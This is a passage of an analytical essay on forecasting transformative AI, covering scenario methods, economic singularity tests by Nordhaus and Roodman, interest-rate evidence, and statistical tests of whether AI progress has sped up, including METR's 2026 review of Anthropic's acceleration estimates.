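A written scenario describes one path in enough detail for readers to see how its parts fit together. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, drawing on trend extrapolations and wargames, and gave it two endings, a race and a slowdown. They set it in 2027 because that was their modal year, the single most likely one. Their medians were later because their forecasts had a long tail of late dates. Many readers mistook the year in the title for the year by which the forecasters expected AI to arrive.

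Adding detail to a scenario makes it more useful but less likely to come true. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance. Showing that one detail is unlikely doesn't refute the underlying forecast, nor do several correct details confirm it. A later section covers how *AI 2027* has fared.

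The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses broader scenarios in *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026). Progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates in the four scenarios, and the outcomes range from AI that is little better than today's to AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive abilities. The OECD treats all four as plausible but doesn't assign them probabilities, so a government can't use them to decide how much to spend on preparing for each. It can still check whether a policy would work in all of them.

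The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel about three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but transforms little. In the rapid one, it outperforms any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The moderate scenario lies between them. Panelists estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched what had happened. In results published in late 2025, the average estimate was 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, leaving about half for moderate.

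Those shares are not quite probabilities, because experts with different expectations can give the same answer. One who is certain that 2030 will fall on the border between moderate and rapid might answer 50% for each scenario, expecting the panel to split evenly. Another might answer 50% because they think each scenario has an even chance of being obviously right.

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around one date. They think governments should prepare for advanced AI the way defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. Plans should be easy to change, and a government should decide in advance which observations would make it reconsider them. The triggers they suggest include the automation of half of AI research and AI completing several-week software projects without help.

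AI would reach that trigger of two working weeks around the end of 2026 if GPT-6 Astra can finish a 40-hour task and horizons double every 3.6 months. But the suggested wording doesn't specify a success rate or whether benchmark tasks count, and those choices could move the date by years. A government would have to settle both beforehand to avoid an argument later. A 20% chance of an event doesn't by itself help an official decide what to do about it, so Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the expected date would change under a different investment policy.

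### What went wrong with climate ensembles

Climate scientists have combined models and scenarios for decades, and AI forecasters are running into some of the same difficulties. The first is that models share code and ideas. In *Climate model genealogy*, Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013) showed that climate models fall into families whose results resemble one another. Pennell and Reichler (2011) estimated that a set of 24 models carried about as much information as eight independent ones.

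If *n* models have errors of the same typical size, and any two have a correlation of *ρ*, averaging them reduces the error only as much as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent models would. A correlation of just 0.09 is enough to reduce 24 models to eight. Three forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 1.15 independent ones.

Many forecasts of transformative AI also build on one another. Davidson's model and GATE base their training requirements on Cotra's method. The AI Futures Model uses the same kind of feedback as Davidson's model, and Kwa based his model on the AI Futures Model. Most of them use similar estimates of compute growth. Their rough agreement on the late 2020s and early 2030s is therefore much weaker evidence than the same agreement among four independent forecasts would be. A forecaster would learn more from another model if it used different data or a different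 mechanism, which is why Sarma and colleagues suggest bringing in econometricians and historians of technology.

The second difficulty is that the spread of an ensemble may not show how probable each outcome is. In the models available for the 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), doubling the carbon dioxide in the air eventually warmed the planet by 1.8 to 5.6°C. Several models gave results near the top of that range, but the ensemble wasn't a random sample of all possible models, so the share of models with high results was not the chance that they were right. The IPCC also used observations and evidence from past climates, and judged 2 to 5°C very likely.

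Readers can make the same mistake with scenarios that have no probabilities. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider warned in 2001 that if the IPCC did not say how likely its emissions scenarios were, readers would make up their own odds. A reader might give each of the OECD's four trajectories a 25% chance. If the OECD had split accelerating progress into two versions, the same reader would give the two a combined 40%, though nothing about AI had changed.

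The third is that every member of the ensemble can leave out the same thing. In its 2007 report, the IPCC excluded rapid changes in the flow of ice sheets from its ranges for sea-level rise, because the models of the time couldn't represent them well. The IPCC stated this exclusion, which meant that the top of the range was not the worst case. The AI Futures forecasts now exclude deliberate slowdowns, and the earlier ones couldn't show what a bug or a missing input would do. Most of the runs would also leave out a war that cut off the supply of chips, or a new training method that needed a hundredth of the compute.

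Cotra's unassigned 10% is a simple way to deal with this. In the three-model example, a forecaster who reserves 10% for futures that none of the models covers can scale the original 49% down to 44%. The crossing might happen by 2028 in all of those futures or in none of them, so the forecast becomes a range from 44% to 54%.

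## Tests on economic data

If AI is going to transform the economy, economic statistics may show signs of it beforehand. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus looked for such signs in American data. He revised the paper in 2017 and published it in 2021. He defines a singularity as a sharp rise in economic growth after information technology crosses some boundary. His threshold for growth is 20% a year, the lower end of Cotra's range.

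Nordhaus warns that rapid technical progress does not necessarily speed up economic growth. The cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year from 1940 to 2014, yet American productivity growth peaked in the 1950s and then slowed. Production also needs labor, energy and materials, so better computers can transform the economy only if they can replace those inputs.

### How growth could accelerate without limit

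Nordhaus's model has two inputs. One is information capital, which improves quickly, and the other is everything else, which he treats as labor. If *K* is the amount of capital, *A* its productivity and *L* the amount of labor, output *Y* grows at the rate

*g*(*Y*) = *α* × (*g*(*A*) + *g*(*K*)) + (1 − *α*) × *g*(*L*).

Here *α* is the percentage by which output rises when effective capital, *A* × *K*, rises by 1%. In a competitive economy it equals capital's share of national income.

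What happens to *α* depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labor, businesses raise the ratio of capital to labor they use by *σ*%. When *σ* is constant,

*α*/(1 − *α*) is proportional to (*AK*/*L*)^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*).

If *σ* is exactly 1, capital's share never changes and growth settles at a constant rate. If *σ* is below 1, capital's share shrinks as capital grows more plentiful, and the slow-growing input limits economic growth. If *σ* is above 1, capital's share rises towards 100%, and output becomes proportional to effective capital.

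At that point growth accelerates without limit. Suppose the productivity of capital rises 10% a year, people invest a fifth of output, capital doesn't wear out, and each dollar of capital initially produces 50 cents of output a year. The capital stock then grows 10% a year and output grows 20%. Ten years later each dollar of capital produces $1.36 a year, so investing a fifth of output makes capital grow 27% a year and output 37%.

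In Nordhaus's simulation, however, with *σ* at 1.25 and labor constant, growth takes about 70 years to exceed the chart's range. Because the exponent in the formula is then only 0.2, raising capital's share from 40% to 80%, which multiplies *α*/(1 − *α*) by six, takes a 7,800-fold increase in effective capital per worker. Wages are growing 200% a year by year 80, even as labor's share of income falls towards zero.

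Consumers could also speed up growth by spending a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices fall fastest. Nordhaus checked this with up to 89 categories of American consumption from 1929 onward and found that spending had shifted slightly the other way, which lowered growth by about 0.1% a year. Even a shift toward those goods could only raise the economy's growth rate to that of its fastest sector, so it couldn't produce unlimited growth.

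### The six tests

The model implies that several things should happen before growth takes off. The table gives the tests in the 2017 revision. The figures for information capital combine information-processing equipment with intellectual property, such as software and research.

| Expected before a singularity | American data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labor above 1 | Estimates on both sides of 1 | Ambiguous |
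| Rising productivity growth | Peaked in the 1950s; about 1% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Rising capital share of income | Up almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Ratio of capital to output fell from 1960 to 2012 | Negative |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | 4.6% in 1960, 10.1% in 2012 | Positive |
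| Productivity accelerating outside information technology | No general acceleration from 1987 to 2014 | Negative |

The last test looks for progress that statisticians have missed. If they underestimate how much an airline's computers have improved, the airline will seem to get more output from the same inputs, so its measured productivity will jump. Nordhaus found only one standout industry, computers and electronics itself, where productivity grew about 8% a year. The 2015 version tested wages and the price of capital goods instead of the elasticity and mismeasurement, and both tests also failed.

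Two of the six tests are weaker than they look. One relies on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, which Nordhaus acknowledges needn't stay constant. An AI that could do a whole job would make capital a much better substitute for labor than any machine in his data. The capital-output test is ambiguous within the model because the ratio stops rising once output is proportional to effective capital. A constant ratio could therefore mean either that the singularity is far away or that it has arrived.

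Nordhaus extrapolated the trends in the two tests that passed to estimate crossing dates. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share passes 80%. At 0.47 percentage points a year, capital's share would take 85 years to rise from about 40% to 80%, which gives his date of 2100, plus or minus 20 years depending on the period he used for the trend. His summary table gives 100 years instead, or about 2115. He puts the date for information capital more than a century away. Extending the growth in its share between 1960 and 2012 gives about 2150.

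These dates depend on the slopes of the early 2000s continuing. If AI made capital's share rise by two points a year, the 85 years would become 20. The tests are therefore better evidence that the economy wasn't approaching a singularity by 2014 than of when it might approach one. *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post on the 2015 version, points out that this is far from the only possible economic model of a singularity and calls for a simple one that fits the data better.

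### The same signs in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates this exercise every month. It keeps Nordhaus's tests of productivity, capital's share and information capital, and drops the other three. The lab finds the elasticity and unmeasured productivity too hard to track. It drops the capital-output ratio because growth driven by capital would probably eventually lower it, the opposite of what Nordhaus tested for. The tracker also adds some indicators, for a total of 12.

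In the July 1, 2026 edition, two indicators gave strong evidence of a transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The strong evidence came from capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business capital. Information-processing equipment had recovered to its early-2000s share, which counted as mild evidence. Growth in output, total-factor productivity and labor productivity stayed neutral. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation", so Nordhaus's results have changed little with more than a decade of new data.

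Even the two strong results may be weaker evidence than they sound. For each indicator, the lab fits a trend to data up to 2019, then simulates what would have happened if the indicator had stayed at its 2010 level with its usual fluctuations. It counts a current value in the top 5% of the simulations as strong evidence, and one between the 80th and 95th percentiles as mild evidence. For example, an indicator that has risen by 0.3 points a year since 1997 and typically fluctuates by one point would be 4.8 points above its 2010 level by 2026. It would count as strong evidence even though its trend has not changed since before modern AI. The lab chose this rule because it regards a persistent trend as evidence. But the lab's notes describe both strong indicators as continuing their historical upward trend, so neither shows that AI has accelerated its growth.

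If nothing had changed since 2010, about 2.4 of the 12 indicators would be in the top 20% of their simulations by chance. Six were, but some of them overlap, since software counts in two. The mild evidence from information equipment and electricity generation could come from the data-center boom alone. Companies are buying chips because they expect AI to be valuable, and the spending would look the same in these data even if that expectation turned out to be wrong.

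### Whether the economy would show early signs

The main objection to Nordhaus's tests is that aggregate data would hardly change until AI had replaced much of human labor. National accounts weight every activity by what people pay for it, so a small sector can grow extremely fast without affecting the total much.

Suppose an AI sector doubles its output every year, its prices hold up, and the rest of the economy grows 2% a year. When the sector is 0.1% of the economy, total growth is 2.1%, which looks like an ordinary year. Three and a half years later, the sector is 1% of the economy and growth is 3%, still within the normal range. Less than five years after that, growth passes 20%. Nordhaus's productivity tests would therefore be negative until shortly before the transformation.

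AI that speeds up research might affect the data even less at first. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would by itself dramatically raise growth and lower labor's share of income, while automating research would speed up these changes but might not cause them alone. An AI like Karnofsky's PASTA could therefore arrive well before capital's share started to rise faster.

A theory that predicts a sudden transformation with no early signs in economic data gains no support from their absence, and economic data can't test it until it is too late to matter. Other data can test it sooner, because AI would still have to get much better at real work before the transformation. Time horizons and companies' records of delegated tasks can show whether that is happening.

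How much the negative results should change a forecast depends on which kind of transformation the forecaster expected. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance to no transformation this century, 30% to a gradual one that should already be visible, and 30% to a sudden one. They think the chance of seeing flat productivity data was 95% under the first, 30% under the second and 90% under the third. After seeing the data, they should give the three about 51%, 12% and 36%, so only the gradual transformation becomes less likely.

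One commenter took a similar position in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the published paper. They accepted the tests as evidence against a singularity soon, and said that economic arguments of this kind would probably lead them to put the chance of one by 2100 below 50%. But they thought Nordhaus relied on a fairly small amount of short-term data and a very opinionated model of technological change.

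### Roodman's model of the last 12,000 years

A much longer record gives almost the opposite answer. David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, fitted a single equation to estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The basic version, in Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, is

growth rate of *y* = *s* × *y*^*B*,

where *y* is world output. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. If *B* is positive, a bigger economy grows faster, perhaps because it has more people to come up with ideas that everyone can use. Roodman's estimate of *B* is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%. Output then becomes infinite on a finite date. If the growth rate is now *g*, the time left is

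1 / (*B* × *g*).

History has been far less smooth than this, so Roodman added random shocks at every moment, using methods that economists developed to price stock options. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), the plain-language account, describes 10,000 simulated histories that start in 10,000 BCE. Actual output mostly stays between their 40th and 60th percentiles. In some runs the economy takes off thousands of years earlier than it did, as it might have if someone had invented the wheel sooner.

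Starting from the economy of 2019, Roodman's fitted model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. He had hoped that adding randomness would make an explosion possible rather than inevitable, but the model gives a 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance of no explosion. Roodman reads the infinity as a sign, not a literal forecast, that output may increase enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or that the world economy is unstable enough to collapse.

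The model fits recent decades badly. Roodman refitted it using only the data before each date and checked whether it would have predicted what came next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, so the industrial revolution was a bigger break than the model predicts. All four values since 1990 were low relative to the predictions, because growth has been slower and steadier than it predicts.

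Under the formula for the time left, ignoring random shocks, an explosion in 2047 would require growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019. But world output had doubled since 2000, which is about 3.7% a year. Starting from that rate gives a date around 2069. The forum commenter reached a similar figure by arguing that slow periods tend to persist, as fast ones do, and guessed that this adds at least 20 to 40 years to Roodman's date.

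There is also reason to doubt that the old pattern still holds. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas. That loop has weakened since population growth peaked in 1968. Something like PASTA could restore it, but then the date of the explosion depends on when such AI arrives, and 12,000 years of output data contain no information about that.

Roodman's best argument is that steady growth needs more explaining than accelerating growth. Standard growth theory easily explains why growth should accelerate, but it produces steady growth only when economists assume some input that grows steadily by itself. American output per person has grown about 1.7% a year since 1820, while population growth, the most plausible source of that steadiness, has fallen fourfold. Nobody has a good explanation for the steadiness, so two centuries of it are weaker evidence about the next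 century than they seem. That is reason to take the possibility of a growth explosion this century seriously, but it doesn't justify the 32-year range around 2047, which accounts for the randomness of history and errors in the estimates but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong.

### What interest rates imply

Financial markets might react to transformative AI before the economy does. In January 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise if investors expect it. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer in 20 years, or if they expect AI to kill everyone, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. Long-term real rates were low at the time, and Chow and his colleagues concluded that markets did not expect either kind of transformative AI within 30 years. They later formalized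 the argument in a 2025 paper, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites as grounds for including real rates in its tracker.

The usual formula for the real interest rate is

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *θ* × *g*,

where *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* the yearly risk of extinction, *g* the expected growth of consumption, and *θ* how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. Take an impatience of 1%, no extinction risk and *θ* at 1. Growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 20% gives 21%. A bond's yield is roughly the average of these yearly rates over its lifetime, so a 30-year bond can react to a transformation 20 years away, while a ten-year bond can't.

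This suggests that yields should be very sensitive to AI, but they aren't if investors are unsure. The table shows the yields when investors think there is some chance that growth will jump from 2% to 20%.

| Chance of the jump | Ten-year bond, jump in 5 years | 30-year bond, jump in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 6.5% | 4.8% |
| 100% | 12.0% | 9.0% |

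In this model, a 20% chance of transformative AI raises the 30-year yield by only 0.6 percentage points, a tenth of the rise under certainty. The effect is small because investors buy the bond mainly for futures in which they will need the money, and they would need it less if AI made them rich. A 20% chance can't add more than 0.74 points, however extreme the growth. Low real rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't regard transformative AI as nearly certain, but they are compatible with investors giving it a 20% chance.

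Real rates have since risen. An earlier edition of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker classified the ten-year rate as neutral, and the July 2026 edition classified it as mild evidence. In both editions, the lab described rates as elevated but not decisively outside their historical range, so the change probably reflects a small move across the cutoff. Government borrowing and central-bank policy also affect real rates. So does the AI boom, because companies that borrow hundreds of billions of dollars for data centers push rates up whether or not their investment pays off.

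*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) isolates the effect of AI by examining how bond yields moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields on government and corporate bonds typically fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks. In a model like the one above, that means investors lowered their expectations of growth or gave less weight to extreme outcomes such as extinction or an end to scarcity.

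This is evidence against the idea that each new model convinced investors that a transformation was coming. It doesn't show that they thought one unlikely, because prices react only to surprises. If GPT-4's successors were worse than investors had expected, yields would have fallen even while investors still expected transformative AI. Some people may also save more because they expect AI to take their jobs while others collect the gains, and more saving lowers rates. Few major models came out in those two years, and other news moved bonds in the same weeks, so the test needs repeating on the much more capable models of 2025 and 2026.

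### How much warning each method could give

How much warning economic growth gives depends on what causes the acceleration. In Roodman's equation, growth passes 6% a year about 30 years before the explosion and 20% about nine years before it, so the first clear break with the past would come about two decades before Nordhaus's threshold. In the example of the AI sector that doubles every year, growth goes from 6% to 20% in about two and a half years. Official statistics come out late and get revised, which could take up much of that time.

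| Method | What it can detect | Possible warning |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's tests | Capital replacing labor across the economy | Decades if gradual, a few years or less if sudden |
| Roodman's model | A return to the long-run pattern of accelerating growth | Decades, with no way to date an AI breakthrough |
| Real interest rates | Investors' belief that growth or extinction risk will soar | Up to the lifetime of the bond, if investors are right |

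Interest rates are the only one of the three that could move before AI affects production, but a rise in yields is informative only if investors know something about AI's prospects. It adds little if they get their ideas from the same benchmark charts as everyone else. Productivity data respond later but don't depend on anyone's expectations. A rise in long-term real rates while productivity stayed flat would fit either a coming transformation or an investment bubble. To tell them apart, a forecaster would need to see whether productivity accelerated in the industries using AI.

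## Testing whether AI progress has sped up

A forecaster can also set a threshold for how fast a capability score rises, such as twice as fast as before, rather than for the score itself. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold like this. In 2026, the company let METR spend 11 weeks going through Anthropic's internal data to see how much the company's progress had accelerated.

### Fitting a line that bends

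The usual test compares a straight line with a line that bends once. If *y* is the score, *t* the date and *k* the breakpoint, the bent line is

*y* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × max(0, *t* − *k*).

The last term is zero before the breakpoint, so the score rises by *b* a year until then and by *b* + *c* a year afterwards. The slope ratio is therefore (*b* + *c*)/*b*, and a ratio of 1 means the pace hasn't changed. A computer tries many breakpoints, fits both slopes for each, and keeps the breakpoint with the smallest sum of squared errors.

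The bent line always fits at least as well as the straight one, because setting *c* to zero makes them the same. To decide whether the improvement is worth the extra complexity, statisticians often use the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = *n* × ln(*S*/*n*) + *p* × ln(*n*),

where *n* is the number of AI models, *S* the sum of squared errors and *p* the number of fitted parameters. The line with the lower BIC wins. The bent line has two extra parameters, *c* and *k*. With nine models it wins only if it cuts the squared errors by at least 39%, while with 30 models a cut of 20% is enough.

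### Searching for the breakpoint

Choosing the breakpoint after looking at the data makes a chance fluctuation look more significant than it is. Suppose progress in each of 12 quarters is equally likely to be above or below average, and the underlying pace never changes. The chance that four consecutive quarters picked in advance are all above average is 1 in 16, or 6%. But the chance of finding such a run somewhere in the 12 quarters is 30%. Someone who spots the run, dates the acceleration to its first quarter and then tests only those four quarters would report 6% instead of 30%.

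BIC penalizes the breakpoint as one ordinary parameter, which may be too small a penalty when the breakpoint was found by searching many dates. A better check is to simulate thousands of records with a constant pace and the same scatter as the real record, then search each for its best breakpoint. If 15% of them produce a slope ratio at least as large as the real one, the evidence for a speed-up is weak, even if the bent line fits well. A forecaster can avoid the problem by choosing the breakpoint beforehand, or by waiting to see whether later models follow the steeper line.

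### Epoch's finding for 2024

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI put the breakpoint for the best ECI score at April 2024. After that, the score rose about 15 points a year, about 90% faster than before, so the earlier pace must have been about 8 points a year.

Epoch AI also tested other trend shapes, including curves that speed up gradually and a version with separate lines for reasoning models and all others. Progress had sped up on three of the four capability measures it examined, but these measures overlap in the models they cover, so they are not fully independent evidence. The faster pace has continued since Epoch AI's first analysis, which used data up to December 2025. In a later analysis, with data up to September 2026, the best score was still rising by about 14 points a year.

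The date of the speedup is less certain than the speedup itself. The usual explanation is reasoning models, but OpenAI didn't release the first of them until months after the estimated breakpoint of April 2024. Either the true breakpoint was later or something else had already raised the pace.

### Other ways to get a bend

The best score across all companies can start rising faster even if no company's own pace changes. If one company gains 8 points a year and another starts 6 points behind but gains 14, the second takes the lead after a year. The best score then rises 14 points a year instead of 8, a slope ratio of 1.75.

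The revenue figures in Todd's article on a possible AI acceleration show a similar effect. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined growth rate moved towards Anthropic's as Anthropic became a larger part of the total.

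A single company's trend line can also steepen when the company catches up with its rivals by adopting a method they have already proved. The blogger nostalgebraist thinks this happened at Anthropic (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*). On this reading of the public ECI scores, the slope roughly doubled for OpenAI in 2024 and for Anthropic in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the two doublings don't multiply into a fourfold speedup for the industry.

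The timing of releases can have the same effect. Suppose a company's models improve steadily by one point a month, and it releases each model six months after finishing it. If it then releases its next model as soon as it is finished, three months after the previous release, the public sees nine points of progress in three months, and the slope appears to have tripled.

The scale itself may account for part of the apparent acceleration in time horizons around 2024, because the best models were passing through the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. But the flat stretch can't explain why horizons kept growing quickly after passing 30 minutes.

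Indexes like the ECI have a different weakness because their estimates of progress depend on assumptions about faulty questions, especially when models have nearly mastered the benchmarks. Suppose a model's score on a test rises from 90% to 95%, a gain of 0.75 in log-odds. If 3% of the questions have wrong answer keys, the highest fair score is 97%. Measured against that maximum, the same rise is a gain of 1.31, so progress looks 75% faster.

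### Anthropic's threshold

One threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, is two years of AI progress in one year, or a slope ratio of 2 in the test. Anthropic measures its progress with the AECI, its own version of Epoch AI's index.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk from the models of the time was very low.

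The first sign of a bend came with Claude Mythos Preview in April. In the system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to eight of its record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6, with a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, but Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, within the usual scatter. Opus 4.7 had no direct effect on the slope ratio because Mythos Preview had come out earlier with a higher score.

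A single high score is compatible with a wide range of slope ratios. If progress left the old line *m* months before Mythos Preview, the ratio is

1 + 5.8 / (13.6 × *m*/12).

Moving the breakpoint two months earlier, to around the release of Opus 4.6, gives 3.6. Moving it six months earlier gives 1.9, and moving it a year earlier gives 1.4. With only Mythos Preview as evidence, Anthropic could have been well above or well below its threshold.

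In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident in that assessment because its most concrete tests were too easy to measure further improvement. Anthropic was more doubtful still in the private version of the report, where its central estimate was just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The company thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2.

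METR read the public and private versions of Anthropic's report and calculated that one leading indicator in the private version implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

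Anthropic also gave figures below 2 in its later system cards. Zvi cites a figure of at least 1.5 from the card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, and about 1.7 from the card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

### METR's investigation

METR published its own assessment on November 5, 2026. Its staff had worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, doing about as much work as two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about 15 interviews and a review of internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work. The evaluators did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves.

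The estimates vary with the models and assumptions behind them:

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI scores, before and after October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

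The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa notes that it leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models, and that METR got the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 by changing its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. An acceleration of 1.1 would be hard to tell from none, so the case for a large acceleration depends partly on choices that the scores don't determine.

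METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The figure is also consistent with some of Anthropic's acceleration having been catch-up.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got 1.9, compared with 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card, because of data on new unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express gives the models' codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says their training ended in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. To place such models on the timeline, METR could use the date when most employees gained access.

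They also help in judging whether Anthropic's progress jumped once or became permanently faster. At the old pace of 13.6 points a year, a jump of 5.8 points puts the company permanently about five months ahead of its earlier trend. A slope ratio of 1.9 puts it almost 11 months further ahead every year. From the public models alone, one can argue for a single jump at Mythos Preview with no other change. METR thought the newer unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible.

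A jump and a steeper trend can also occur together. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a steeper line, and got a slope ratio of 1.63. Starting the steeper line ten weeks later gave 1.69. These are informal fits to a few points, made with Claude's help. They suggest that a one-time jump explains some, but not all, of the 1.9.

dprkay also found that Anthropic's smaller Opus models had recently been gaining 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 of the Mythos line. The Opus line can't stay that steep for long without overtaking the larger models. One possible reason is that Anthropic can now train Opus models on the output of Mythos, which would be catch-up inside a single company.

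### What caused it

Showing that the pace changed doesn't explain why it changed. An input such as compute or staff can explain a steeper slope only if it started to grow faster, because steady growth was already contributing to the old slope.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This is its strongest causal finding, and it rules out the most obvious alternative to AI as the explanation. It may not rule out Todd's suggested explanation for Mythos Preview, that Anthropic built one unusually large model. dprkay thinks METR might have ruled out compute only as a cause of the steeper slope, not of a jump.

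Hiring is harder to rule out. One Anthropic researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. dprkay guesses that the number of capabilities researchers grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year. If it had grown at that rate since 2024, hiring would explain much of Anthropic's progress but none of its acceleration. The figures needed to check this aren't public.

A new training method is another possible cause. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's bend in late 2025 shouldn't have the same cause as OpenAI's in 2024, which was large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents weren't good enough then. Evidently, a company's slope can double without much help from AI. This argument is strong for late 2025, when METR itself thinks other causes probably played a large role.

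METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. Researchers told METR that AI mainly assists people and does not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. For example, people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and with AI's help they now try many more. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

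Later data could help separate the two explanations. If Anthropic was only adopting a method that OpenAI already had, its slope should have risen once and then stayed constant. If AI is increasingly doing the work, the slope should keep rising as the models improve. dprkay suspects that the acceleration was about 1.5-fold for much of 2026 and reached twofold only recently, which would favor the second explanation, but the difference is well within measurement error.

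Mythos Preview can't have caused an acceleration that began in October 2025, because a model can't speed up the development of models that are already trained. Researchers also need time to learn how to use a new model, so Mythos Preview's effect on later models should have taken some months to appear.

Employees' estimates of how much AI helps them are much higher than METR's figure. In informal Slack polls, staff who used the best internal model in October reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what they reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because people answered with emoji and without much thought. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate for Mythos Preview was 4 times, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic thought even this was somewhat high.

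The polls also measure something different from the pace of AI progress, which can rise much less than the speed of individual tasks. If half the time in a project goes on work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half on waiting for training runs, the project finishes only 1.85 times faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the March survey literally, which would mean that Anthropic is indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour without it. The article considers that very unlikely.

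Anthropic's records of merged code are more objective but have a similar problem. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) argues that the increase still implies researchers became more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. This is his own opinion, and others at METR disagree.

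### The redactions and Anthropic's response

Readers can't check most of this reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public. METR could still disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to weigh AI against the other explanations. METR adds that much of it was open to several interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

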